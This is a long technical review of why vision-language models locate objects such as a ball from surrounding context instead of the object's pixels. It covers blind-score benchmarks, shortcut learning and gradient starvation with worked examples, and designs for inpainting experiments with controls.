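| | Without pictures | With pictures | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
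|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |

The corrected shares are still large, especially for GPT-5.1, but well below 70%. The counts behind this table also conflict with the paper's statement that, for every model and test, accuracy without pictures was greater than the gain from adding them. Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without pictures, and adding them raised its score by 36.7 points. The counts come from a later step in the study, so they may belong to a different run.

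Telling GPT-5.1 that the picture was missing and asking it to guess lowered its accuracy on all three tests. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model uses hidden patterns in the questions when it answers as though it has a picture, and relies on more obvious clues when told to guess. The new instruction also told the model to use its knowledge and write down its reason, so being told about the missing picture was not the only difference. Whatever caused the drop, test designers who ask a model to guess to find questions that can be answered without the picture will miss some of them.

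### What a blind score can show

In the study, a small language model that cannot process images beat the leading vision-language models and human radiologists on held-out questions about chest X-rays. It had trained on 100,000 questions and answers from the same collection, without the X-rays. In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, Marcus takes this as a sign that something is deeply wrong.

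The test is flawed, since a model can pass it without seeing the pictures. But a text-only model's success doesn't show that other models ignore the pictures they receive. Suppose a vision-language model gets 60 out of 100 questions right without pictures and 80 with them. It might use the pictures for all 80, or it might answer 60 from the words and use the pictures only for the other 20. The scores would be the same either way. An experimenter could distinguish the two cases by swapping in pictures that change the right answers, as VQA v2 does with its pairs, and checking whether the model's answers change too.

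Ahmed and colleagues give definitions that make the distinction precise. How much the pictures add to the questions is

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

where A is the right answer, V the picture, Q the question and H the remaining uncertainty. If this quantity is small, the words nearly determine the answer and a blind model can do well. It is a property of the questions and would be the same if no one had ever built a model. For a model's use of pictures they define a separate quantity, G, which is the average difference between its answers to the same question with two different pictures. G is zero only if the picture never affects the answer.

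We mostly learn about I from a blind score, but the claim that a model ignores pictures is about G. Even a high G does not prove good grounding, because a model that answers "tennis" from the racket also depends on the picture.

In the ten domains that Ahmed and colleagues studied, images added between 1 and 77 percentage points to models' accuracy, depending on the domain, so no single percentage can describe how much models rely on images.

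The Mirage study contains evidence that models use pictures, and Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim otherwise. They removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the picture, which left about a quarter of each test. On the remaining MMMU-Pro questions, the models scored 67% to 73% with the pictures. Models that ignored the pictures and guessed again would have scored about 25%.

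On MicroVQA, the models scored only 15% to 23% on the remaining questions, where guessing would give about 20%. The filter had also removed many questions on which the microscope images helped, so these low scores don't show that the models ignored the images. With pictures, GPT-5.1 answered about 641 of the 1,042 original questions correctly, and the filter removed all but 37 of these, or about 604. Without pictures, it answered 456 of the removed questions correctly, so the pictures added at least 148 correct answers there. The remaining questions are those that three strong models all got wrong without pictures, and some may be exceptionally difficult or have wrong answer keys.

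Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) note in *Mirage Probes* that nobody can tell from the output alone whether an answer given with a picture is a mirage. They instead label an answer mirage-like if the model gives the same answer in similar words without the picture. This label would also cover an answer of "tennis" that the model guessed from the question and then confirmed with the photograph.

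Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that mirages come in two kinds. In the first, the model answers from patterns in the text. In the second, it forms an internal representation of a picture that isn't there and answers from that. If they are right, removing predictable questions from a test would not reduce the second kind.

### Why asking for a location makes things worse

The question "Where is the ball?" presupposes a ball, and the required answer format usually has no way to indicate that there isn't one. In the tennis experiment, by contrast, "no" was one of two permitted answers. When a program expects four coordinates, every correctly formatted answer places the ball somewhere. A model that writes one coordinate at a time must also finish naming a place once it has written the first number, unless it breaks the format. GroundAnything's reserved word "None" avoids this problem, as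 would an empty list of boxes.

Scoring can add to the pressure to guess. The model that has found no ball should put the probability of a visible one at 28%. Suppose that, if there is a ball, its best guess is right half the time. Guessing then earns a point 14% of the time. If every picture in the test contains a ball, or the scorer treats "no ball" as a wrong answer, answering "no ball" earns nothing and guessing is the better policy. If the test includes pictures without a ball and gives a point for saying so, answering "no ball" earns a point 72% of the time.

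This explanation is an inference from how the formats and scores work, and the related evidence is mixed. Mirage rates were higher when models were instructed to use the visual evidence, which suggests that a question's assumptions matter. GLaMM, which can mark the pixels of the objects it mentions, reported every removed piece of sports equipment as still present, although He and colleagues suggest that it may have done badly because they gave it no region of the picture to examine. Shikra, whose training also included locations, noticed removed objects more often than any other model in BEAF, so learning to give locations does not always make a model worse at recognising that an object is missing.

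Offering a way to decline would not eliminate the problem, since the models in MissingBench-Verified had a "not visible" option and often failed to choose it. An experimenter could measure the effect of the prompt format by testing the same edited sports photographs with two prompts, one asking for the ball's coordinates and the other asking for the coordinates or the word "none". If most of the false locations disappeared with the second prompt, the format would have caused most of them. Any that remained would need another explanation, such as the model inferring a ball from the rest of the scene even though its pixels are missing.

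## Why do models come to rely on context?

A model can learn to rely on the players because of its training data, the way training works, its design, or the way its answers are scored. The evidence is much better for some of these causes than for others.

| Possible cause | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Balls and players appear together in the data | Experiments with edited pictures |
| Captions seldom say where things are | Counts of captions, and some training experiments |
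| Photographers frame the action | Inferred |
| Training favours features that are easy to extract | Experiments and proofs, mostly with small classifiers |
| A small ball leaves a weak signal | Experiments, mostly with objects other than balls |
| The encoder learned to match whole pictures with captions | Mostly inferred |
| The language model adds its own expectations | Experiments on large, obvious features |
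| Training scores the answer, not the evidence behind it | Inferred |

### What the training data leave out

Tennis rackets in COCO nearly always appear with a person. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, tested whether such pairings affect CLIP, which supplies the visual encoder for LLaVA-1.5 and many other models. They counted the words in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million web pictures with captions, and calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of each pair of words:

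PMI = log [p(both words) / (p(first word) × p(second word))]

Suppose "ball" appears in 2% of captions and "player" in 1%. If the words were independent, both would appear in 0.02% of captions. If both actually appear in 0.2%, they occur together ten times as often as they would by chance, and the PMI is ln 10, or about 2.3.

The researchers generated 200,000 pictures, each showing an object for CLIP to name alongside another object. CLIP's accuracy was 14 percentage points higher on the 5% of pictures with the highest PMI than on the 5% with the lowest. An image generator may draw unusual pairs badly, so the researchers also pasted small pictures of other objects into real photographs, and the gap was still 10 points. A much larger version of CLIP did little better than the smallest on the generated pictures.

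Fine-tuning CLIP on photographs with pasted objects cut the gap on new photographs of that kind to 1 point, but barely helped on the generated pictures. Qu and Xie did not retrain CLIP from scratch on data with different pairings, which would have tested the cause more directly. They also found that LLaVA-1.5 tended to answer "Yes" to questions about things that often occur together, regardless of the right answer. This could help explain why LLaVA-1.5 reported balls that researchers had erased from tennis photographs.

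Captions cause a different problem, because people leave out what is obvious. Someone who posts a photograph from a stadium might write "at the game today!" but is unlikely to say where the ball is. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, searched several collections for words such as "left of" and checked samples by hand to see whether the words described something visible. They estimate that 0.1% of captions in LAION's two-billion-picture collection contain such spatial language, compared with 3.7% in COCO and 4.7% in LLaVA-1.5's training data. Negation is also rare, at about 0.1% in both LAION and COCO. A model trained on such captions has very few examples of statements like "there is no ball in this picture" to learn from.

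Kamath and colleagues found that larger datasets and models did not reliably produce the missing skills, but that training on captions written to include the omitted information helped. Captions that omit this information are therefore a well-supported cause of poor spatial reasoning. The claim that they also cause models to place balls near players is an inference.

The framing of photographs is another plausible cause. When photographers keep the action in the middle, the ball is more often near the centre, as it is in the Spot the Ball pictures. No study appears to have varied the framing of training pictures and measured the effect. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) describes the common assumption that models favour the positions that were most informative in their training data, but the image encoder it examined favoured the beginning and end of its sequence of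 image patches, not the middle.

### Why the easier feature wins

A model can ignore a correlation in its training data. Yet several experiments have found that models often don't learn to rely on the ball's pixels, even when those pixels always give the right answer and the players only usually do.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, studied neural networks' tendency to learn simple rules. They built artificial data in which a single threshold on one feature separated the two classes. The other features were more complex. The classes alternated along them in five or seven bands, so a rule based on one of these features needed several thresholds. To see which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which broke its link with the right answer.

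Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the complex ones made no difference, even when there were 249 of them and each was enough to classify every example. The same thing happened with pictures of a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle, where one class paired a 0 with a car and the other paired a 1 with a truck. The networks used only the digit, although a network could learn to tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy.

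In the most relevant version of Shah and colleagues' experiment, the simple feature predicted the correct label only 95% of the time, while the complex features always did. The networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data. When the researchers removed that feature, networks of the same kind learned the complex ones and scored 100%, so the simple feature had kept the earlier networks from learning them.

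Simplicity is one reason a feature may be easy to use, and size is another. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the right answer, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it. Since an ideal classifier may also make some use of context, they define shortcut bias by comparison:

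shortcut bias = model's reliance on the cue − ideal classifier's reliance on the cue

Researchers trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the class. When the circle was larger, the network relied on it too much, even if the square's colour predicted the class better. In another test, the network classified birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, and it used the background more than an ideal classifier would. It did better on birds against the "wrong" background when the researchers shrank the background or removed its colour.

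Their theory gives a rough exchange rate between the two properties. In an approximate analysis of a network with one hidden layer, the output is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger value of

availability × μ

where availability is the scale of the feature in the input and μ is a measure of predictivity. For a feature that is right 90% of the time, μ is 1.28, and for one that is right 99% of the time, it is 2.33. The weaker feature therefore wins if its scale is more than 2.33 / 1.28 = 1.8 times as large. In a sports photograph, a player covers many times more pixels than the ball.

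### A worked example

A classifier with only two features shows how models come to rely on context. Suppose it must predict whether the ball is in the left or right half of a photograph. The target feature comes from the ball's pixels and is always correct, but its values are small, +1 for left and −1 for right. The cue is the side on which a player has a raised hand. It matches the ball's side in 90% of photographs, and its values are larger, +10 for left and −10 for right.

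The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score. A positive score means "left". Let y be +1 if the ball is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. The margin, m = y × score, is then positive when the answer is right. Training minimises the usual loss for this kind of classifier:

loss = ln(1 + e^(−m))

For each photograph, the gradient of this loss pulls the weight on a feature x by

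pull = y × x × 1 / (1 + e^m)

The last factor is the probability that the classifier still gives to the wrong answer. Confident right answers therefore produce almost no pull.

1. Both weights start at zero, so the wrong answer has a probability of 0.5 in every photograph. The average pull on the target's weight is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The pull on the cue's weight is 10 × 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 4, because the 10% of photographs in which the cue is wrong pull the other way.
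2. A feature's contribution to the score is its weight times its scale. The cue's weight grows 8 times as fast as the target's and counts 10 times as much, so its contribution grows 80 times as fast.
3. The classifier soon becomes confident about the ordinary photographs, where the cue is right. When the cue contributes ln 9, or about 2.2, the wrong answer has a probability of 0.1 in ordinary photographs and 0.9 in the exceptions. The pulls on the cue now cancel out, since 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9.
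4. At that point, the pull on the target is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, down from 0.5. The ball's pixels are as informative as before, but the ordinary photographs produce little error for the target to correct.

The table shows the classifier's progress when each training step changes the weights by 0.01 times the average pull. The last column shows how fast it would have learned the target without the cue.

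| Training step | Cue's contribution | Target's contribution | Pull on target | Target's contribution without a cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.005 | 0.42 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 1.69 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 2.06 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 1.42 | 1.41 | 0.10 | 2.18 |

The classifier gets every exception wrong until the target's contribution overtakes the cue's, just after step 1,000. Without the cue, the target would have reached the same strength by about step 450.

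Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) analyse this slowdown in neural networks in *Gradient Starvation*. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which found that frequent features deprive rarer ones of gradient. Pezeshki and colleagues define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first would weaken the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens in a simplified network when the two features differ in strength and the network's learning of one is tied to its learning of the other.

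In one of their experiments, a network had to sort handwritten digits into low and high, and the digits' colour usually matched the answer. It scored 91.1% in training but 23.7% on a test in which the colours were mostly reversed. However, the researchers had mislabelled a quarter of the digits, so shape could predict the label at most 75% of the time, while colour predicted it 80% to 90% of the time. The experiment is less convincing as a result, because the network may have relied on colour simply because it was the better predictor.

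Their experiment with photographs of celebrities avoids this problem. The network had to classify a person's hair as blond or dark, which is visible in the hair itself, but blond men made up only 0.85% of the training set. It scored 94.6% overall but 40.4% on its worst group. Adding a penalty that should reduce starvation according to the theory raised the worst group's score to 83.2%, which is good evidence that starvation was part of the cause.

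### Does the target ever catch up?

If training continued in the two-feature example, the cue's contribution would settle at about 1.1, while the target's would keep growing and eventually exceed it, because only the target can help the model get the exceptions right. A real network, however, has other ways to get them right.

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran almost the same experiment with 298 extra features of random noise. They trained the classifier on 1,000 examples, then tested it on data where the cue was right only 10% of the time. After 50,000 passes through the training data, it classified every training example correctly, but its test accuracy was still below 40%. It classified about 90% of the test examples correctly where the cue was right, and about 30% where it was wrong.

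The classifier had memorised the exceptions. Adding a copy of one exception's noise to the weights raises that example's margin by about 298 units but typically shifts any other example's by only about 17 (the square root of 298). Combining the large cue with a little memorised noise required smaller weights than relying on the target, and this kind of training tends towards the solution with the smallest weights. The networks that Shah and colleagues trained on the 95% feature show the same pattern, with 98% to nearly 100% accuracy in training and about 95% on new data.

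Hermann and colleagues found little shortcut bias in purely linear models, which seems to conflict with this result. The difference may arise because their artificial data had no separate noise features that a linear model could use to memorise the exceptions.

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) study when a network that has learned a cue can still learn the target. They use a small network in which the target is whether two inputs match and the cue is a single input. They prove that the network learns the cue first, and exponentially fast. If examples where the cue is wrong are rare enough, the network still gets almost all of them wrong after as much training as it would have needed to learn the target alone. In simulations with more of these examples, learning of the target caught up with learning of the cue, but the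 network did not forget the cue. In a simplified version of the model, the network's reliance on a cue that is right 90% of the time settles at ln 9, the log-odds that the cue is right.

*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) explains how the exceptions can help a model learn the target. In the worked example, they supply 10% of the training signal for the target at the start, and half once the cue contributes ln 9. Capable models can then overcome their initial bias. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) adds that the randomness of training on small batches favours the target, while training on all the data at once favours the shortcut.

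The amount of data matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest description of the right answers:

total cost = bits to describe the rule + N × extra bits per example

where N is the number of training examples. A hand rule is short but makes mistakes, and correcting them costs bits. Suppose that the ball rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe and is always right. If the hand rule is right 90% of the time, correcting it costs 0.47 bits per example, and the ball rule becomes the better choice after about 21,000 examples. If the hand rule is right 99% of the time, that takes about 124,000 examples.

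Marty and colleagues found that networks trained on coloured digits switched features roughly as this account predicts. But more data can also hurt, because a model may eventually learn complicated cues that work only for the sources in its training set, such as one broadcaster's camera positions.

These experiments and proofs mostly concern classifiers that choose between two labels. Vision-language models train on far more varied data and in several stages, so we can only infer that the same process leads them to rely on the players instead of the ball.

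### How the design adds to the problem

A ball that fills only part of one image patch has very low availability. *Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) divided questions into five groups by the size of the relevant region and found that accuracy fell markedly for the smallest. Small things may also be harder for other reasons, so *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) tested size directly by cropping pictures to the text relevant to each question. Accuracy on small text rose significantly.

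However, cropping both enlarges the target and removes surroundings that can mislead a model even when the target is clear. Raising the resolution of the whole picture is a cleaner test because it keeps the context. The higher-resolution SPHINX model described earlier was much better at noticing that sports equipment was missing.

The encoder's training probably makes information about small objects even less available. CLIP learns to match each picture in a batch with its own caption rather than the others. If the right caption is "volleyball match" and the rest are about kitchens and dogs, the net and the players are enough to identify it. The training rewards the encoder for representing the ball only when the ball helps distinguish the right caption from another in the batch.

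Longer captions may not help much. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) found that the text encoders in CLIP and similar models favour the first words of a caption and sentences that summarise the whole picture. Moving informative details later in the caption made the caption harder to match with its picture. This suggests that mentioning the ball at the end of a long caption would have little influence, but the result isn't a direct test of what the image encoder learns. SpurLens found biases in image encoders themselves.

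The language model then adds associations from its own training, which includes far more text than images. It has learned from text that soccer involves a ball at someone's feet, so it can answer that the ball is at a player's feet while using little information from the image tokens.

### What the score rewards

Most training scores only the answer. If the right answer is "left", a model gets the same credit for finding the ball as for following the raised hand. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) argues that the usual loss for language models gives the same gradients to a rule based on correlation as to one based on the cause.

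That is true only while both rules give the same answers. In the earlier test set of 100 photographs, the hand rule and the ball rule both scored 90%, but they failed on different pictures, so their training rewards would still differ on those pictures. If blur made the ball harder to find and reduced the ball rule's accuracy to 85%, the hand rule would earn more reward, and training would favour it. This argument is an inference from how scoring works. Measuring the effect would require an experiment that trained the same vision-language model with and without a reward for using the right evidence.

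### Weak signals or unreliable use?

These causes suggest two explanations for a wrong answer about the ball. The information may have been too weak by the time it reached the language model, or it may have arrived intact but had too little influence on the answer.

A simple way to look for the problem is to blur the region that matters. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, did this with six models and three sets of questions, and found that the blur left next-word probabilities nearly unchanged in 40% to 97% of cases. But both explanations predict this result, because blurring a ball changes nothing if the model either never received a usable signal from it or received one and did not use it.

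Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, found a way to separate the two. They asked three small models to count the legs in pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs, and the models scored close to zero. They then trained an image generator, using only ordinary photographs, to redraw pictures from the models' final-layer image tokens. When they gave it the tokens from the altered animals, 93% to 98% of the redrawn pictures had the wrong number of legs, as in the original. The generator had never trained on such animals, so the information must have come from the tokens.

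The models therefore still had the evidence at the last layer but did not base their answers on it. The evidence may have been hard to use, though. The researchers had to train extra network layers to extract it, and the model writes its answer from a different position in the sequence, which the information may not have reached in a usable form.

Li and colleagues also tested whether six models could use or ignore a picture on request, using 3,049 examples in which the picture contradicted common knowledge. For each example, they told the model to consider only the image, then to ignore it. On average, the models followed both instructions correctly for 14.7% of examples. Choosing at random between the two possible answers would give 25%, but the models did worse because they often favoured the same answer under both instructions.

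Models sometimes gave the usual answer when they should have used the picture. They also used the picture after being told to ignore it, for example by calling a watermelon's rind red because it was red in the image. A weak visual signal can't explain that second mistake. When the researchers adjusted the models' internal activity along one learned direction, the average rose to 37.7% without any instruction, while a random direction gave 5.9%. An experimenter can therefore change the balance between picture and expectation without improving the visual input.

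When told to use the evidence, models followed a picture 45.7% of the time and a sentence stating the same fact 73.9% of the time. Part of this gap exists because the sentence gave the answer outright, while some pictures required counting or judging weight.

This is strong evidence that models can fail to use visual information they have, but it does not show whether they have that information about the ball. Li and colleagues chose large, obvious features, such as an animal's legs, because encoders are known to lose small objects and fine texture. A distant ball may cover only a fraction of one image patch, while an animal's legs cover many.

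A weak signal is the more likely explanation when the ball is 7 pixels wide in the model's input, and the gains from higher resolution support it. If the ball is large and in plain view, the model is more likely to be using the visual evidence unreliably. The COOCo experiments support this second explanation, since adding noise to the surroundings alone reduced some naming errors. Both problems can affect the same answer, because a model that already gives the ball's pixels too little weight will rely even more on the players when the ball is faint.

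## How can one test whether a model relies on a particular cue?

To find out whether a model uses the players to locate the ball, an experimenter has to vary the ball and the players separately. They mostly appear together in ordinary photographs, so a right answer could come from either. Editing the photographs separates them, but the edits themselves can affect the model's answers, so the experiment needs controls. A few useful tests need no editing.

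### Four versions of one photograph

Suppose we suspect that a model reports a ball because there are players in action. We could test this as follows:

1. Write down the suspected cue and what it predicts. Here the cue is a group of players in mid-rally, and the prediction is that the model will say "yes" more often when they are in the picture.
2. Take 200 volleyball photographs that show both a ball and players. Use inpainting to make three copies of each, one without the players, one without the ball and one without either.
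3. Ask "Is a ball visible in this picture?" about all four versions, each in a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.
4. Calculate the share of "yes" answers for each version.

A court with players in action is the typical context for a ball, and an empty court is an untypical one. Suppose the shares, which are invented, come out like this:

| | Players in action | Empty court |
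|---|---|---|
| Ball present | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Ball absent | 0.34 | 0.03 |

Two differences summarise the table:

target effect = "yes" rate with the ball − "yes" rate without it, in the same context

context effect = "yes" rate in the typical context − "yes" rate in the untypical one, with the ball present in both or absent from both

The target effect is 0.96 − 0.34 = 0.62 with players and 0.78 − 0.03 = 0.75 without them, or 0.685 on average. The context effect is 0.96 − 0.78 = 0.18 with the ball and 0.34 − 0.03 = 0.31 without it, or 0.245 on average. This model's answers depend mostly on the ball, but adding players to a court without a ball raises its rate of hallucinated detections from 3% to 34%.

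The context effect is larger when the ball is absent. Part of the reason could be that 0.96 is close to the maximum, which leaves the players little room to raise the rate. On the log-odds scale, which has no ceiling, the players add 1.9 when the ball is present and 2.8 when it is absent, so the ceiling doesn't explain the whole difference. With 200 photographs, the margin of error on the 0.31 is about ±0.07 if we treat the versions as separate samples, and usually smaller if we compare versions of the same photograph.

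This design can't detect a cue that stays the same in all four versions, such as the net. It also treats the players as a single cue, although the model might depend only on their arms. Testing that would require further edits that lower only the arms.

### Why ordinary accuracy is not enough

An ordinary test might consist of matches with a ball and empty courts without one. The model above would score 96.5% on equal numbers of each, and so would two very different models:

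| "Yes" rate | Ball and players | Ball only | Players only | Neither | Accuracy, ordinary pictures | Accuracy, the other two kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example model | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 96.5% | 72% |
| Model that uses only the ball | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| Model that uses only the players | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 96.5% | 3.5% |

In ordinary pictures, the ball and the players are present or absent together, so the difference in "yes" rates, 0.96 − 0.03 = 0.93, is the sum of the average target and context effects. In the other two kinds of picture, one appears without the other, so the difference, 0.78 − 0.34 = 0.44, is the average target effect minus the average context effect. We need both differences to calculate either effect.

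*Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports that scores on standard benchmarks stayed stable when the researchers weakened the visual evidence. A method that seems to improve grounding on such a benchmark may therefore only make better use of the scene.

In the small ORIC pilot by Li and colleagues, GPT-5 answered all of the ordinary questions correctly but only about 60% of those that went against the scene. The target and context effects therefore add up to 1.00 and differ by about 0.21, which makes the target effect about 0.60 and the context effect about 0.40. The 0.40 also includes anything else that made the new objects harder to recognise.

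The full benchmark suggests a smaller context effect. GPT-5 reported 71% of the objects that were present but unexpected and 11% of those that were absent but expected, a difference of 0.60. Since the object and context effects can't add up to more than 1, the context effect on comparable questions could be at most 0.20. An older model, LLaVA-1.6-13B, had rates of 82% and 32%, close to the 78% and 34% in the invented example.

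Even the smaller estimate may partly reflect how Li and colleagues chose the questions. To select unexpected objects, they gave GPT-5 the names of the larger objects in each photograph and kept the smaller ones that it predicted would be absent. Some misses may therefore be due to the objects' small size. An experimenter can avoid this problem by editing photographs to keep the object the same and change only its surroundings.

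### Making the pictures at scale

Replacing one object with another can supply all four combinations at once. Suppose an image generator replaces the only laptop in an office with a zebra. Asking about both objects in both pictures gives:

| | Original picture | Edited picture |
|---|---|---|
| "Is there a laptop?" | Present, typical | Absent, typical |
| "Is there a zebra?" | Absent, untypical | Present, untypical |

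Yang, Jordan and colleagues (2025) built a collection that could support such a test, though they used it for other purposes. COinCO, described in *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context*, contains 97,722 edited COCO photographs. In each, Stable Diffusion replaced one object with one from a randomly chosen COCO category, such as a kite, a cow or a sports ball. An object detector then checked that the new object was recognisable.

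Three large vision-language models judged whether each new object made sense given its location, its size and the objects around it. They agreed on 73,929 pictures, and labelled 64,879 of the new objects out of context and 9,050 in context. In a sample of 1,000, these labels matched people's judgments 95.1% of the time.

However, the automatic checks could bias a test of context. In a trial, the detector missed about a third of the successful edits. If it missed unexpected objects more often than expected ones, the collection would lose the pictures in which context misleads models most, and the test would underestimate the effect of context. Using models to decide what is typical is also risky, because the models under test may have the same biases. People should judge at least a sample.

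Yang and colleagues also tried to check whether models trained on COinCO learn about context or traces of editing. They trained small models to judge whether an object fits, then tested them on 2,000 unedited COCO photographs. Accuracy rose from 47.6% to 91.4% for location and from 52.6% to 83.2% for size, which they take as evidence that the models understand context.

This check is weaker than it looks because "fits" was the right answer for every unedited object, so a model that always answered "fits" would score 100%. A model that had learned to associate obvious editing traces with misfits would also do well, since unedited photographs have none. A better check would include real photographs of objects in odd places.

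### Did the edit change anything else?

Any edit can change an answer for reasons that have nothing to do with the cue. The simplest control is to edit an irrelevant region of the same size:

net effect = share of answers that change after removing the cue − share that change after editing an irrelevant region

If removing the players changes 30% of answers and editing the stands changes 8%, the net effect of removing the players is 22 percentage points. The control region, here the stands, should be about as detailed as the players and about as far from the ball, since an empty patch of floor is much easier to repaint convincingly. Asking about the unedited picture twice also helps, because some models change their answers without any edit.

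Another control is to repeat the experiment with a different inpainting method. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, did this in a study of which objects matter most to a description. Their method, Counterfactual Semantic Saliency, removes one object at a time and measures how much the description changes:

saliency of an object = 1 − average similarity in meaning between descriptions with and without it

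The study used 307 photographs and 1,306 edited copies, and compared 19 models with 227 people. No person saw two versions of the same scene.

Two groups of people agreed on the most important object in 73% of scenes, while models agreed with people in 57% to 65%. The removed object's size and closeness to the centre affected the models' descriptions more than people's. Removing a fishing rod from one photograph changed people's interpretation from fishing to something like a pile of trash, but all 19 models treated another object as more important. The researchers attribute this to a much larger white bird in the photograph.

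Models that were more sensitive to size than people also tended to agree less with people about which object was most important (correlation −0.61, p = 0.02). But Wen and colleagues tested four attributes this way, and a simple correction for four tests would raise the p-value to about 0.08. The correlation for centrality was only −0.23, which could easily be chance. These results make size and centrality good cues to test, but they concern descriptions, so they do not show that a model asked for the ball's location will point to something large or central.

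Wen and colleagues made the original edits with Nano Banana 2, then remade all 1,306 with MAT, an older program that works differently. The main differences between models and people remained, so a quirk of one program probably didn't cause them. A flaw shared by both sets of edits could still have caused them, because both sets used the same outlines of the objects.

An edit can also change things outside the outline. When Nano Banana 2 removed a television, it removed the pink light that the television's LEDs cast on the wall. Wen and colleagues measured these outside changes and found that they correlated only weakly with the size of the removed object (−0.17). The changes also affected people and most of the models about equally, so they don't explain the models' greater sensitivity to size. In sports pictures, the equivalent is a shadow left on the court after the ball is removed, which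 could lead a model to report a ball that it would otherwise have recognised as missing.

Software can detect some editing traces that people can't see. CAT-Net, which looks for traces of JPEG compression, was the best of four forgery detectors tested on COinCO. It located the edited pixels with an F1 score of 76.5%, without having been trained on that collection. This doesn't show that vision-language models use such traces, but an experimenter can reduce the risk that they do by saving all versions in the same way and having the editor redraw the ball in the version that keeps it.

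In *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored the visible editing traces in 124 pictures from which they had removed an expected object, and compared the scores with ten models' false reports of that object. None of the ten correlations was statistically significant, but nine were negative, as we would expect if clumsier edits made the removal slightly easier to notice. The models all received the same pictures, so this is only a hint that imperfect editing could make models look better grounded than they are.

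### What a removal test can miss

If removing an object changes the model's answer, the answer depended on something in that region, but the model may still not distinguish the object from similar ones. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) describes a test on a detector that finds seals on ice. Removing the seal ended the detection in 36 of 44 pictures, and the paper concludes that the detector relied on the seal's shape, not the background.

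The researchers then replaced seals with boats. Only 20 of the replacements looked plausible, but the detector still classified half of the boats as seals. It may have learned to detect something closer to "dark shape on ice" than "seal". A ball test should therefore also replace the ball with another object, such as a white shoe or a round lamp. If the model calls the lamp a ball, it is using the right part of the image but relying on too crude a feature.

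The detector still reported a seal in eight of the 44 pictures. The paper gives their average confidence as 0.108, down from 0.696, but that figure makes more sense as an average over all 44 pictures, with the 36 lost detections counted as zeros. The eight would then have an average confidence of about 0.59, so removing the seal would have made little difference to the detector's confidence in those pictures.

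Selecting pictures by the model's answers can hide failures. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning, removed objects with LaMa and kept only the pairs in which a model found the object in the original and didn't report it in the edited copy. This filter suited the study's purpose, which was to examine cases where the model had used real evidence of the object. But it also removed every hallucinated detection, so the remaining pairs can't be used to estimate how often the model relies on context.

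### Changing the question

The wording of the prompt is part of the context, so a test should vary it while keeping the image the same. In DO-Bench, Wang and colleagues first asked whether an object was present. They then added a statement of the user's belief before the question, and increased its confidence from "I suspect there is no" object to "I believe" and "I am certain". For absent objects, the statement presumably claimed that the object was there, although the paper prints only the version that denies it.

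They summarise the answers as

PriorRobust = 100 × (1 − (A + B) / 2)

where A is the rate at which the model denies objects that are present, averaged over the levels of confidence, and B is the equivalent rate of false reports. A separate score, PerceptionAbility, is the share of present objects that the model reports when the picture is cropped to the object or its immediate surroundings.

| | PerceptionAbility | PriorRobust |
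|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7 | 91.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.5 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.7 | 81.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 81.1 | 61.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 67.9 | 21.8 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 89.1 | 8.4 |
| Always answering "yes" | 100 | 50 |

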